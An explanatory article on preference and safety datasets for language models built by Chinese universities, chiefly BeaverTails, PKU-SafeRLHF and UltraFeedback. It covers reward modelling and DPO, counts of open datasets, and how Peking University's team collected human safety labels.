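# Preference and safety datasets for language models built by Chinese universities

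## Preference datasets and the three best-known Chinese ones

A preference dataset records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, for many pairs of answers. Developers use these records to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers that people find helpful and avoid answers that could do harm. Since 2023, university groups in China have published several large preference datasets that anyone can download. The three best known are BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from Peking University, and UltraFeedback, from Tsinghua University. All three are in English. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four public preference datasets chosen because earlier work used them often. Two of them are UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The other two came from the American company Anthropic and from LMSYS, the group behind a website where visitors vote between anonymous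 chatbots.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a labeller's choice between them. For example, a user might ask a chatbot, "There is limescale in my kettle. How do I get rid of it?" One answer reads, "Fill it halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, wait half an hour and rinse twice." The other reads, "Limescale is a deposit that hard water leaves behind." Both are accurate, but a labeller asked which is more helpful will pick the first.

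*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, reports that answers sampled from the model were often as good as the ones annotators wrote. Touvron and colleagues concluded that they could move annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

A pile of comparisons only covers the answers in it, so the developer first trains a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to model paired comparisons in statistics, links those numbers to the labellers' choices:

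P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the reward model gives the vinegar answer 2.0 and the other answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the vinegar answer 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice, which is 0.20 here. If the labeller had clicked on the wrong answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a penalty of 1.70, and training would pull the scores towards the mistake.

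The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 82%. A reward model trained only on comparisons can rank two answers to a dangerous question, but no score marks the point where an answer becomes safe.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. Touvron and colleagues at Meta also used a simpler variant, in which they sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and trained on it. The reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the comparisons,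 so the team collected fresh comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of its model. A public dataset cannot do this, because its answers come from whatever models its makers had at the time. Even so, the team saw no harm from mixing open datasets into its own data, and left them in.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, is short. The RLHF problem, with its penalty for drifting, has an exact solution: the best model is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Write p₀(A) for the probability of answer A under the starting model,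 p(A) for its probability under the trained one, and Z for the rescaling factor. Solving for the reward gives

r(A) = β·log(p(A)/p₀(A)) + β·log Z

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β·log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β·log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

Everything on the right side of the formula comes from the language model and its starting copy, so the developer can fit the formula directly to the preference pairs, much as in ordinary supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues reported results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning, though they left open how well the trained model handles prompts unlike those in the data. DPO also made published preference pairs more useful, because a small laboratory that had them and an open model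 now had nearly everything it needed for preference training.

### The open data of mid-2023

There were not many such files. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, counted the pairs in the open preference datasets that they set beside their own:

| Dataset | Preference pairs | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | Two replies from a chat model |
| OpenAI summarization | 92,858 | Summaries, mostly of Reddit posts |
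| OpenAI WebGPT | 19,578 | Answers written with the help of web search |
| OpenAssistant (OASST1) | 17,966 | Replies in conversations that volunteers wrote |
| QA Feedback | 17,118 | Long answers to factual questions |

Anthropic Helpful is part of a larger dataset, HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of a model and then chose the less harmful of two replies, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Pref-CTRL* (2026) reports that the full dataset has 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs.

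Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is missing from the table, although Cui and colleagues used it to train one of their reward models. It has about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments across 18 subject areas. The comments in each pair reply to the same post, and readers' votes take the place of labels made for the dataset. A comment counts as preferred only if it received more votes and had not been visible for longer than the other, which stops older comments from winning on exposure alone. People wrote the comments, whereas chatbot developers mostly need judgements on text that models produce.

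The combined size of the existing datasets looks respectable with SHP included, but Cui and colleagues still called data the "first and primary issue" holding back preference training in open models. They objected that each dataset was small, covered only one task, or, like SHP, provided no feedback more detailed than community votes.

By the time of the *Llama 2* paper, Touvron and colleagues at Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons. The open datasets they listed contained about 1.5 million, but more than a million of those came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The rest add up to roughly 460,000, a third of Meta's total. Meta's conversations also averaged 3.9 turns, while every open dataset listed except Anthropic's had a single turn. Meta published the Llama 2 weights but not its comparisons or reward models. The accuracy of those reward models was still rising with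 each new batch of data, so an outside team with a tenth as many comparisons had good reason to want more.

Safety data was even scarcer. Of the open datasets Meta listed, only the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF covered safety, and Meta counted 43,966 comparisons in it.

### The two groups

PKU-Alignment is a research team at Peking University led by Yaodong Yang of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a page on the team's work, lists his fields as reinforcement learning, game theory and systems of many interacting agents. Before it turned to chatbots, the team worked on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its reward while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, under a limit. The team's public code page includes a software framework and a set of test environments for this kind of training.

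That background explains how the team's datasets are structured. The team's method for language models, Safe RLHF, treats helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost, so it needs a separate model and set of comparisons for each. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore had labellers rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, an arrangement called dual preference. *BeaverTails* gives the example of a question about making methamphetamine. A detailed recipe is both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one, so a labeller who can give only one ranking has to weigh helpfulness against harm without recording how.

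Labellers also marked each question-answer pair as "safe" or "unsafe". These labels provide the fixed reference point that Bradley-Terry scores lack. Ji and colleagues added a term to the cost model's training loss that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost separates the two.

Tsinghua's natural language processing group, THUNLP, is much older. It dates from the 1970s, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page on WantWords, a dictionary site that the group runs. Maosong Sun leads the group, and Zhiyuan Liu is on its faculty. Both co-wrote the UltraFeedback paper. The group and the start-up ModelBest founded OpenBMB, the non-profit whose account distributes UltraFeedback. ModelBest came out of a Tsinghua language-processing laboratory in August 2022, and in August 2026 it began the supervised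 preparation that precedes a stock-market listing in China, as Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) reported.

Seven of the paper's twelve authors list Tsinghua as an affiliation. Among them, Guanming Yao also lists ModelBest, and Lifan Yuan also lists the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Of the other five, three worked at Ping An Technology, part of the Ping An insurance group, one at the internet company Tencent and one at Renmin University in Beijing. Tsinghua researchers had already built the UltraChat collection of conversations and the UltraLM chat model, and Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback to improve UltraLM. They were interested in general quality and deliberately added no safety conversations.

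### The three datasets side by side

| | BeaverTails | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2023 | October 2023 | June 2024 |
| Prompts | 16,851 | 63,967 | 44,600 |
| Size | 333,963 safety labels; 361,903 preference pairs for each of two rankings | 255,864 scored answers; 340,025 preference pairs | 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels; 166,800 preference records |
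| Source of prompts | Questions written to provoke harmful answers, from Anthropic's red-team data and the Safety-Prompts collection | Six public instruction datasets | Mostly model-written: 63.6% by Alpaca3-70B, 14.0% by WizardLM-30B-Uncensored |
| Answering models | Alpaca-7B | 17 models, four drawn at random per prompt | Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B, Alpaca3-8B |
| Labeller | About 70 crowdworkers | GPT-4 | 28 annotators working with AI |
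| Licence | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial use) | MIT (almost any use) | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Venue | NeurIPS 2023, Datasets and Benchmarks | ICML 2024 | ACL 2025 |

The details for the last column come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and UltraFeedback's licence comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *UltraFeedback*. Alpaca-7B is a small model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's first LLaMA on 52,000 instructions. The Peking University team made the other Alpacas by training Meta's later models the same way.

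The figures in the size row make all three datasets look larger than they are, for different reasons. BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels, but they cover only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because several crowdworkers judged the same pair. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can form six pairs, so its 63,967 prompts could yield at most 383,802 pairs. The actual total is 340,025, and ties between equally scored answers probably account for most of the difference. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, so the six pairs are far from independent. The main PKU-SafeRLHF file on PKU-Alignment's download page has 83,400 rows, half the number in the paper. Each row holds one pair of answers with both rankings. A separate file of 81,100 rows holds the version in which annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness in a single choice.

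Cui and colleagues called UltraFeedback the largest of all preference and critique datasets, at least twice the size of any other. By number of preference pairs, this is true of the datasets they compared, but SHP and BeaverTails, which they left out, both had more. BeaverTails had come out three months earlier, and they cited it as a safety dataset.

The number of prompts is a better guide to a dataset's breadth than the number of preference pairs. BeaverTails has the most pairs of the three datasets but the fewest prompts. It has over 21 pairs per prompt, compared with about five for UltraFeedback and fewer than two for the main PKU-SafeRLHF file. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt before each comparison, a procedure Touvron and colleagues chose mainly to get the widest possible range of prompts. Measured by prompts, UltraFeedback deserves its reputation for breadth. Its answers also vary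 more, since they come from models as different as GPT-4 and the much weaker Pythia-12B, while nearly everything in the Peking University sets comes from small models related to LLaMA. A developer who wants both general quality and safety needs data from both UltraFeedback and the Peking University sets.

In older work, the name PKU-SafeRLHF may refer to a beta version that circulated before the team released version 1.0 on 13 June 2024. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a PKU-SafeRLHF with more than 330,000 comparisons, about four times as many rows as the main file of the later release. Version 1.0 has different prompts, more harm categories and a different way of labelling, so results obtained with the beta are weak evidence about it.

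## How much open alignment data comes from Chinese groups

Chinese organisations account for about 15% of open safety datasets, and American organisations dominate the field. The Chinese share is much larger among big safety datasets for training, especially those that record preferences between answers.

### The SafetyPrompts review

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic review of open safety datasets for language models. The researchers began in January 2024 with a list of 44 datasets they knew from their own work or earlier papers, which they put on a website. They found 51 more by asking on Twitter and Reddit, and another 49 by searching the references of the papers describing those 95. The resulting 144 datasets date from June 2018 to December 2024. The review covers text datasets related to safety that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging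 Face. It defines safety broadly, to include social bias and moral judgement.

For each dataset they recorded every institution to which any co-author belonged. These came up most often:

| University or non-profit | Datasets | Company | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 15 | Meta | 13 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 15 | Anthropic | 9 |
| UC Berkeley | 14 | Microsoft | 7 |
| University of Washington | 13 | Google | 6 |
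| Carnegie Mellon University | 12 | Alibaba | 4 |

In the review by Röttger and colleagues, only four of the twenty organisations that published the most datasets are outside the United States: Bocconi University in Milan, where three of the four reviewers work (11 datasets), Oxford (5), the Chinese University of Hong Kong (4) and Tsinghua (4). Peking University is not in the top twenty, although it produced BeaverTails.

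A dataset with authors at Stanford and Berkeley counts for both, so the figures overlap and do not add up to a share for each country. A ranking of organisations can also understate a country where many institutions publish one or two datasets each. Of the 156 institutions in the review, 101 appear only once. The website has continued to grow, and *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) lists 149 datasets as of April 2025. The catalogue does not give countries, but going by the lead authors' institutions, about 23 of the 149 (15%) come from mainland China or Hong Kong. A dozen or so universities, laboratories and companies produced them.

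The true figure may be somewhat higher. China blocks Twitter and Reddit on the mainland, so the appeals for suggestions on those sites probably reached fewer researchers there. The search through references partly made up for this, but PKU-SafeRLHF is still missing from both the review and the later catalogue. It had been on Hugging Face for six months when the review closed, and it seems to meet every condition for inclusion.

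A dataset's language doesn't reliably show where it was built. Ten of the 144 datasets are only in Chinese, compared with 113 in English and one each in Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish. But a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands led the work on CHBias, one of the ten, and BeaverTails, which a Chinese group built, is in English.

The larger problem with the overall count is that most of these datasets are tests. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 serve only for evaluation, so developers can use them to detect bad behavior in a model, but they are not meant for training a better one. Only six consist of good conversations made specifically for training. One of the six, UltraSafety, is Chinese, with 3,000 prompts from Renmin University and Tsinghua. The largest, the American WildJailbreak, has 261,534.

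### Large safety datasets for training

Large datasets that developers can train on provide a fairer test of the premise. The table lists only text datasets that have at least 40,000 entries and are meant, at least in part, for training chatbots to respond safely or training the filters that screen their conversations.

| Dataset | Entries | Maker | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 | Peking University | Question and answer with a safety label; preferences between answers |
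| WildJailbreak | 261,534 | Allen Institute for AI and partners | Prompt and safe answer |
| OIG Moderation | 200,811 | Ontocord (US) | Conversation with ratings of the caution needed |
| CValues | 145,000 | Alibaba | Preference pair, in Chinese |
| Safety-Prompts | 100,000 | Tsinghua University | Prompt and ChatGPT's answer, in Chinese |
| BeaverTails | 99,734 | Peking University | Question and answer with safety labels; preferences between answers |
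| Dialogue Safety | 90,000 | Meta and partners | Message with a safety label |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | Allen Institute for AI and partners | Prompt, sometimes with an answer, and safety labels |
| ProsocialDialog | 58,137 | Allen Institute for AI and partners | Conversation with constructive replies |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 44,849 | Anthropic | Preference between answers |

Four of the ten datasets are Chinese, and they contain 45% of the entries. Most of the sizes come from Röttger's catalogue, but three rows differ from it. The catalogue gives BeaverTails 333,963 entries, which is the number of safety labels, not distinct question-answer pairs. For CValues, the catalogue lists only the 2,512 test items, while *COIG-P* (2025), a paper on Chinese-language preference data, lists the 145,000 preference pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF is not in the catalogue.

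Safety-Prompts is a borderline case. Röttger describes it as a way to evaluate Chinese models, but Tsinghua's conversational AI group, which made it, offers it for "evaluating and improving" safety, according to the repository record at Ecosyste.ms. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, according to SourcePulse's *Safety-Prompts by thu-coai*. If Safety-Prompts counts, then by the same standard so would BAD, a set of 78,874 conversations that Meta collected to test chatbots and also used to train safety filters. Three of nine datasets are Chinese if both are excluded, and four of eleven if both are included. Either way the share is about a third, roughly twice the Chinese share of the whole catalogue. A thorough search for American datasets missing from the catalogue might lower it further.

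The contrast is sharper for preference data, since only four of the ten datasets record a preference between answers and three of those are Chinese. A developer in 2024 who wanted a large open dataset of safety preferences in English could choose between Anthropic's, from 2022, and the two from Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University. This largely explains the team's prominence. Still, its two datasets contain 364,734 answers to only 61,451 prompts, whereas every entry in WildJailbreak pairs a prompt with a single answer.

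### General preference data

No comparable review covers preference data about general quality. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a complete list as hard to compile because new datasets keep appearing. The list in *COIG-P* has ten English datasets, and UltraFeedback is the only sizeable one from a Chinese university. American and British groups have produced many others:

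| Dataset | Year | Maker | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 2023 | UC Berkeley | 183,000 prompts, each with seven answers that GPT-4 ranked |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | Nvidia | About 37,000 answers with human ratings |
| PRISM | 2024 | University of Oxford and partners | 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people living in 38 countries |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Nvidia | About 21,000 answers with human ratings |
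| Tulu 3 preference mix | 2024 | Allen Institute for AI | About 270,000 pairs, mostly with labels from GPT-4o |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | Nvidia | About 40,000 human preferences |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Meta | Almost 200,000 human comparisons from five countries |

Nectar came out a month after UltraFeedback and also relied on GPT-4. It ranks seven answers per prompt, which form 21 pairs, for a total of about 3.8 million pairs compared with UltraFeedback's 340,025. Its release suggests that Chinese groups were not the only ones producing large-scale AI feedback.

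Western groups have also put more work into who judges the responses. PRISM includes a survey of every participant, so researchers can compare the preferences of different kinds of people. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Nvidia collected several human judgements on each HelpSteer3 item and used the majority view, across general chat, science, code and several languages. UltraFeedback has no human labels. The human annotators for the Peking University datasets were a small group who followed fixed guidelines, which suits applying a safety standard better than studying how people's preferences differ.

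Chinese-language preference data was scarce until 2025. *COIG-P* lists six earlier datasets, which total about 637,000 pairs. More than half of those pairs are from a Chinese translation of Anthropic's data, and another 52,000 come from a Microsoft project. The COIG-P team, from the open research community M-A-P and the organisation 2077AI, trained a model on the existing Chinese datasets and found that most of them made it worse.

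Their own dataset has 1,006,946 pairs, more than all six put together. The team collected 92,784 questions, largely from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and had 15 models answer them. Eight models, five Chinese and three American, scored the answers. The team then drew pairs of answers at random and kept those whose scores differed by more than two points. The method follows UltraFeedback's but uses several models as judges instead of GPT-4 alone. Two postgraduates checked 240 pairs and judged about 91% of them correct. If that sample is representative, about 90,000 pairs in the dataset are faulty. Before this dataset, the best-known preference datasets from Chinese groups had been more useful for research on English than on Chinese.

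### What Chinese companies add

The largest collection of preference pairs from any Chinese group comes from a company, Skywork AI, which is part of the Beijing firm Kunlun Tech. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the collection, which has 40 million pairs. The team gathered existing pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face and worked to find and correct bad labels.

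In the first of two stages, human annotators checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and pulled more of the same kind from the pool. Language models labelled these, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and the reward models from the first stage filtered the rest of the pool without human help and kept 26 million pairs.

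The team's best model trained on this curated part averaged 85.8 across seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model. The gain suggests that the public data contained far more useful information than earlier developers had extracted. But Liu and colleagues report that automatic filtering alone did not work well, so the human effort mattered, though it was comparatively small.

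The 40 million pairs do not belong in the Chinese total, because other people made most of this material. The paper also does not clearly promise to release the data, although it announces the release of eight reward models. Skywork's earlier preference set, with about 80,000 pairs, is public, and *RightDiff* (2026) still used it as general training data in November 2026. The set's sources include Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and the Allen Institute's WildGuardMix, so counting even this set by publisher credits a Chinese company with American labels.

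The same difficulty affects the university datasets. UltraFeedback has a co-author at the University of Illinois and labels from an American model, and many of BeaverTails' prompts come from Anthropic. A count by institution shows who assembled a dataset but not where its contents came from.

Companies also keep much of their data private. Liu and colleagues note that the InternLM2 reward models, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were trained on 2.4 million private preference pairs in English and Chinese. That is more than Meta had for Llama 2. Counts of open data therefore reflect how willing groups are to publish data as well as how much they can collect, and a country could lead in one but not the other.

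### Images and video

Röttger and colleagues left out data for models that handle images, and this is an area where Chinese groups have been especially active:

| Dataset | Year | Maker | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 2023 | University of Hong Kong and partners | About 82,000 prompts; GPT-4V scored the answers |
| RLHF-V | 2023 | Tsinghua University and partners | 5,700 pairs; people corrected false statements about images |
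| RLAIF-V | 2024 | Tsinghua University and partners | About 83,000 pairs with labels from open models |
| SPA-VL | 2024 | University of Science and Technology of China and partners | About 100,000 pairs on safety |
| SafeSora | 2024 | Peking University | About 51,700 comparisons of generated videos |
| Align-Anything | 2024 | Peking University | Preferences over text, images, audio and video |
| BeaverTails-V | 2025 | Peking University | Questions about images, with dual preference and safety labels |
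| InterMT | 2025 | Peking University | About 32,000 human preferences in conversations with images |
| MM-RLHF | 2025 | Kuaishou, Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners | About 120,000 human comparisons |

The size of RLHF-V comes from *Preference Packing* (2026), and that of SafeSora from PKU-Alignment's download page. For comparison, LLaVA-RLHF, an early American project of the same kind, used about 10,000 human preference comparisons. No one has counted multimodal datasets as systematically as Röttger and colleagues counted text datasets, so the Chinese share can't be stated precisely, but the list is long enough to show that a text-only review understates Chinese output. Researchers outside China have begun to use these datasets. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) took harmful images from BeaverTails-V for a dataset they built in Tokyo.

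Two groups made or helped to make 10 of the 13 Chinese university datasets named so far. PKU-Alignment, whose page lists 18 datasets, made six of them. Tsinghua's natural language processing group made or helped to make the other four: UltraFeedback, UltraSafety, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V.

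## How Peking University collected human safety labels

The PKU-Alignment team made BeaverTails in spring 2023 by having a small model answer provocative questions and hiring people to judge the answers. When the team made PKU-SafeRLHF a year later, it changed almost every step, often to fix something that had gone wrong with BeaverTails.

### Prompts and answers in BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues began with more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and Tsinghua's Safety-Prompts. The team took only the opening question of each conversation. They added context to questions that seemed too short or incomplete, but the prompts still average fewer than 14 words.

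Alpaca-7B then wrote several answers to each question. The team set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 1.5. A word that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only about 22 times as likely at 1.5. The team wanted varied answers because nearly identical ones are hard for labellers to compare. The high temperature also produced some garbled and meaningless text.

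Alpaca-7B was more useful here than a better-behaved model would have been, because it often went along with harmful requests and so gave the labellers plenty of unsafe answers. In the full dataset, 55% of the safety labels are "unsafe".

The team released two versions of BeaverTails. BeaverTails-30k has 30,207 answers to 7,774 questions, with one labeller per answer. In the full version, an average of 3.34 labellers judged each answer. All the experiments in the paper use the smaller version, so they don't show how much the extra labels help.

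### One safety label for question and answer

Many moderation filters score each message for toxic language. Ji and colleagues objected that such filters reject many questions that have good answers. One of their red-team prompts asks how to get rid of homeless people. The wording is hostile, but a reply about affordable housing and mental health care makes the exchange harmless.

Conversely, a reply that contains nothing toxic can be unsafe in context. In an example from the labelling guide, a user claims that Jews control the world's finances and the model replies, "I agree!" A filter that looked only at the reply would let it through, but labellers had to mark the exchange unsafe because the model had not objected.

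Each safety label in BeaverTails covers a question and its answer together. Labellers checked the pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They could mark it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category.

Labellers could mark a false answer as safe, because they checked facts only where a mistake could affect someone's safety or concerned law or morality. For example, a model that was asked what happened on January 6th described a presidential election in Ukraine, and the labelling guide classes this answer as safe. An answer that wrongly said it was safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt counted as unsafe. A developer who wants truthful answers therefore needs other data.

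Under the guide, answers about politics should be neutral and present both sides, except on settled moral questions such as whether Hitler was a bad person. The guide also lists encouraging users to join demonstrations as an example of violence and incitement, alongside arson and street shootings. Many developers outside China would not want to train a chatbot on that standard.

### Two rankings of the same answers

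Once the safety labels were in place, labellers saw a question with all its answers and ranked them twice.

For harmlessness, annotators ranked safer answers higher, and every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one. If two answers seemed about equally safe, annotators preferred the one with more evidence, a more neutral stance and less legal risk. A refusal that offered advice or explained the law ranked above a bare refusal.

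That rule keeps the two kinds of label consistent. The cost model learns from both, and they would contradict each other if labellers could call an answer safe and then rank it as more harmful than an unsafe one. The drawback is that a wrong safety label can also cause errors in the ranking. If a question has three safe answers and a labeller marks one of them unsafe, that answer must rank below the other two, so one wrong label can produce two wrong preference pairs. Labellers who disagreed with a safety label could flag the answer and rank it by the label they thought correct. The research team then rechecked every comparison that involved a flagged answer.

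When labellers judged helpfulness, they ignored safety, law, morality and even correctness, and considered only whether the answer gave the user what they wanted. A detailed plan for a crime therefore counted as more helpful than a vague one, and the methamphetamine recipe counted as helpful.

### Two weeks of rejected batches

The researchers paid a contractor, AIJet Data, more than the standard market rate to supply labellers, so that they could be selective. Candidates had to have passed the College English Test, a national exam for Chinese university students, and to score at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' own answers. About 70 of roughly 200 candidates qualified.

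Labellers sent each finished batch to AIJet's inspectors, who reviewed every item and passed the batch on to the researchers. The researchers checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. They considered perfect agreement unrealistic and worried that demanding it would add more of their own biases to the data. They could reject a batch only after two of them had inspected it.

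Peking University's researchers rejected all the work AIJet's labellers submitted in the first two weeks. The labellers were judging whether an answer was safe and ranking it in one pass, and the two teams disagreed about what counted as a harmless reply to a harmful question. They disagreed most about whether an incorrect answer was also harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control and marijuana legalization. Much of the ranking data from this period was unusable, because a harmlessness ranking means little if the safety labels it relies on are wrong. AIJet asked for urgent face-to-face meetings.

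The researchers solved this by splitting the work into the two stages described above. Labellers now answered 14 yes-or-no questions before they ranked anything, instead of making one broad judgement about safety. According to Ji and colleagues, the change raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, labellers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

The large improvement shows that labellers learned to apply the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. Labellers also agreed with one another much less often, especially on the rankings.

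### What PKU-SafeRLHF changed

For the second dataset, the team stopped relying on questions it found online and had language models write 77.6% of the prompts. The researchers first wrote examples by hand and kept 30 for each category of harm, along with guidelines a chatbot should follow in that category. They gave these to Alpaca3-70B or WizardLM-30B-Uncensored and asked for three new questions, from mildly to severely harmful, that each violated a guideline.

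Alpaca3-70B then added a made-up reason for asking to the questions. In one of the team's examples, a factory owner complains about treatment fees before asking about dumping industrial wastewater. The added context raised the average prompt length from 18.5 tokens (words or parts of words) in BeaverTails to 28.1. Ji and colleagues also mapped the prompts of both datasets by meaning and found that the new ones covered a wider area. But Anthropic's red-team questions came from real people, and prompts written by a model may differ from what malicious users actually ask.

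The team also took more care over the answers. After a model answered a question, it wrote ten more candidates. Software picked the three least similar to the original answer and removed any that were garbled, and one of the remaining candidates became the second answer in the pair. By the team's count, this reduced garbled and unclear text by 32% compared with BeaverTails. The team kept the answering models small, at seven or eight billion parameters, so that a university group could train them on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

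The categories of harm grew from 14 to 19. The table groups both lists by theme.

| Theme | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Hate speech and offensive language; discrimination and injustice | Insulting behavior; discriminatory behavior |
| Violence and abuse | Violence and incitement; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; child abuse; animal abuse | Violence; physical harm; psychological harm; human trafficking; animal abuse |
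| Money and property | Financial crime, property crime and theft | Economic crime; white-collar crime; copyright issues |
| Drugs and sex | Drugs, weapons and banned substances; sexually explicit content | Drugs; sexual content |
| Privacy and computers | Privacy violation | Privacy violation; cybercrime |
| Deception and unethical conduct | Non-violent unethical behavior; misinformation about ethics, law and safety | Mental manipulation |
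| Politics and public order | Controversial topics and politics | Endangering national security; disrupting public order |
| Health and environment | | Endangering public health; environmental damage |

The longer list drops the shorter one's separate categories for self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. It adds a category for national security, whose definition includes subverting the government and splitting the country, both of which are also offences in Chinese criminal law.

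Labellers now graded unsafe answers by severity as well:

| Level | Typical harm | Response needed | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, nothing illegal | Simple personal measures | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to death | Government or professional help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Very serious harm to whole groups | National or international resources | 14% |

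The severity levels mainly reflect the scale of the harm, so the death of one person can count as moderate. Nearly three quarters of unsafe answers fall in the middle level, which means the levels distinguish between fewer answers than one would expect from a three-point scale.

### GPT-4 as assistant and inspector

The team had found that human labels varied a good deal even after annotators received extensive training, and that inspectors were too slow. It could not easily add inspectors because each one had to talk to the researchers often. So it used GPT-4 for two tasks.

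GPT-4 labelled every item first. A human labeller then saw the question, both answers, and GPT-4's suggested labels and reasons, and made the final decision. The 28 labellers chose categories and severity levels, ranked the two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also chose one answer overall. The team used human labellers as well as GPT-4 partly because models at the time often refused to deal with sensitive material.

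GPT-4 was also the first of three inspectors:

| Inspector | Share of the batch checked | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 80% |
| Human quality control team | 10% | 85% |
| Researchers | 5–10% | 85% |

Labellers had to redo any batch that failed GPT-4's inspection. This arrangement saves time, but the first inspection is weak because a labeller who accepted all of GPT-4's suggestions without reading the answers would probably pass it. Only the human inspectors could catch the problem.

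Ji and colleagues published how often the parties agreed:

| | Labellers | Quality control team | Project manager | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Labellers | | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Quality control team | | | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Project manager | | | | 88.2% |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. This supports its use as an assistant, although the labellers had already seen its suggestions and so were hardly independent of it. The agreement figures don't demonstrate Ji and colleagues' further claim that the joint process was more consistent than the labelling of BeaverTails. Labellers and researchers agreed on 83.8% of items, whereas the quality checks for BeaverTails had reached 88–92%. The new task had more categories and a severity scale, so it may simply have been harder.

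### A question about bribery

In one finished record shown in the paper, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Answer A explains how to hide the payment. Answer B points out that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting a lawyer, who could seek a lawful settlement.

Labellers marked response A unsafe, put it in three categories (privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime) and graded the harm as moderate. They marked response B safe. They therefore had to rank B higher for harmlessness, and they also ranked it higher for helpfulness.

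Under the BeaverTails guide, answer A would probably have been the more helpful one, since it gives the user what they asked for. In the team's new guide, helpfulness depends first on accuracy, then on how much relevant information an answer provides and how well it follows instructions. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests where to find help is now more helpful than a plain "no". This change brings the two rankings closer together. It also means that a developer who combines both datasets will be mixing two definitions of helpfulness.

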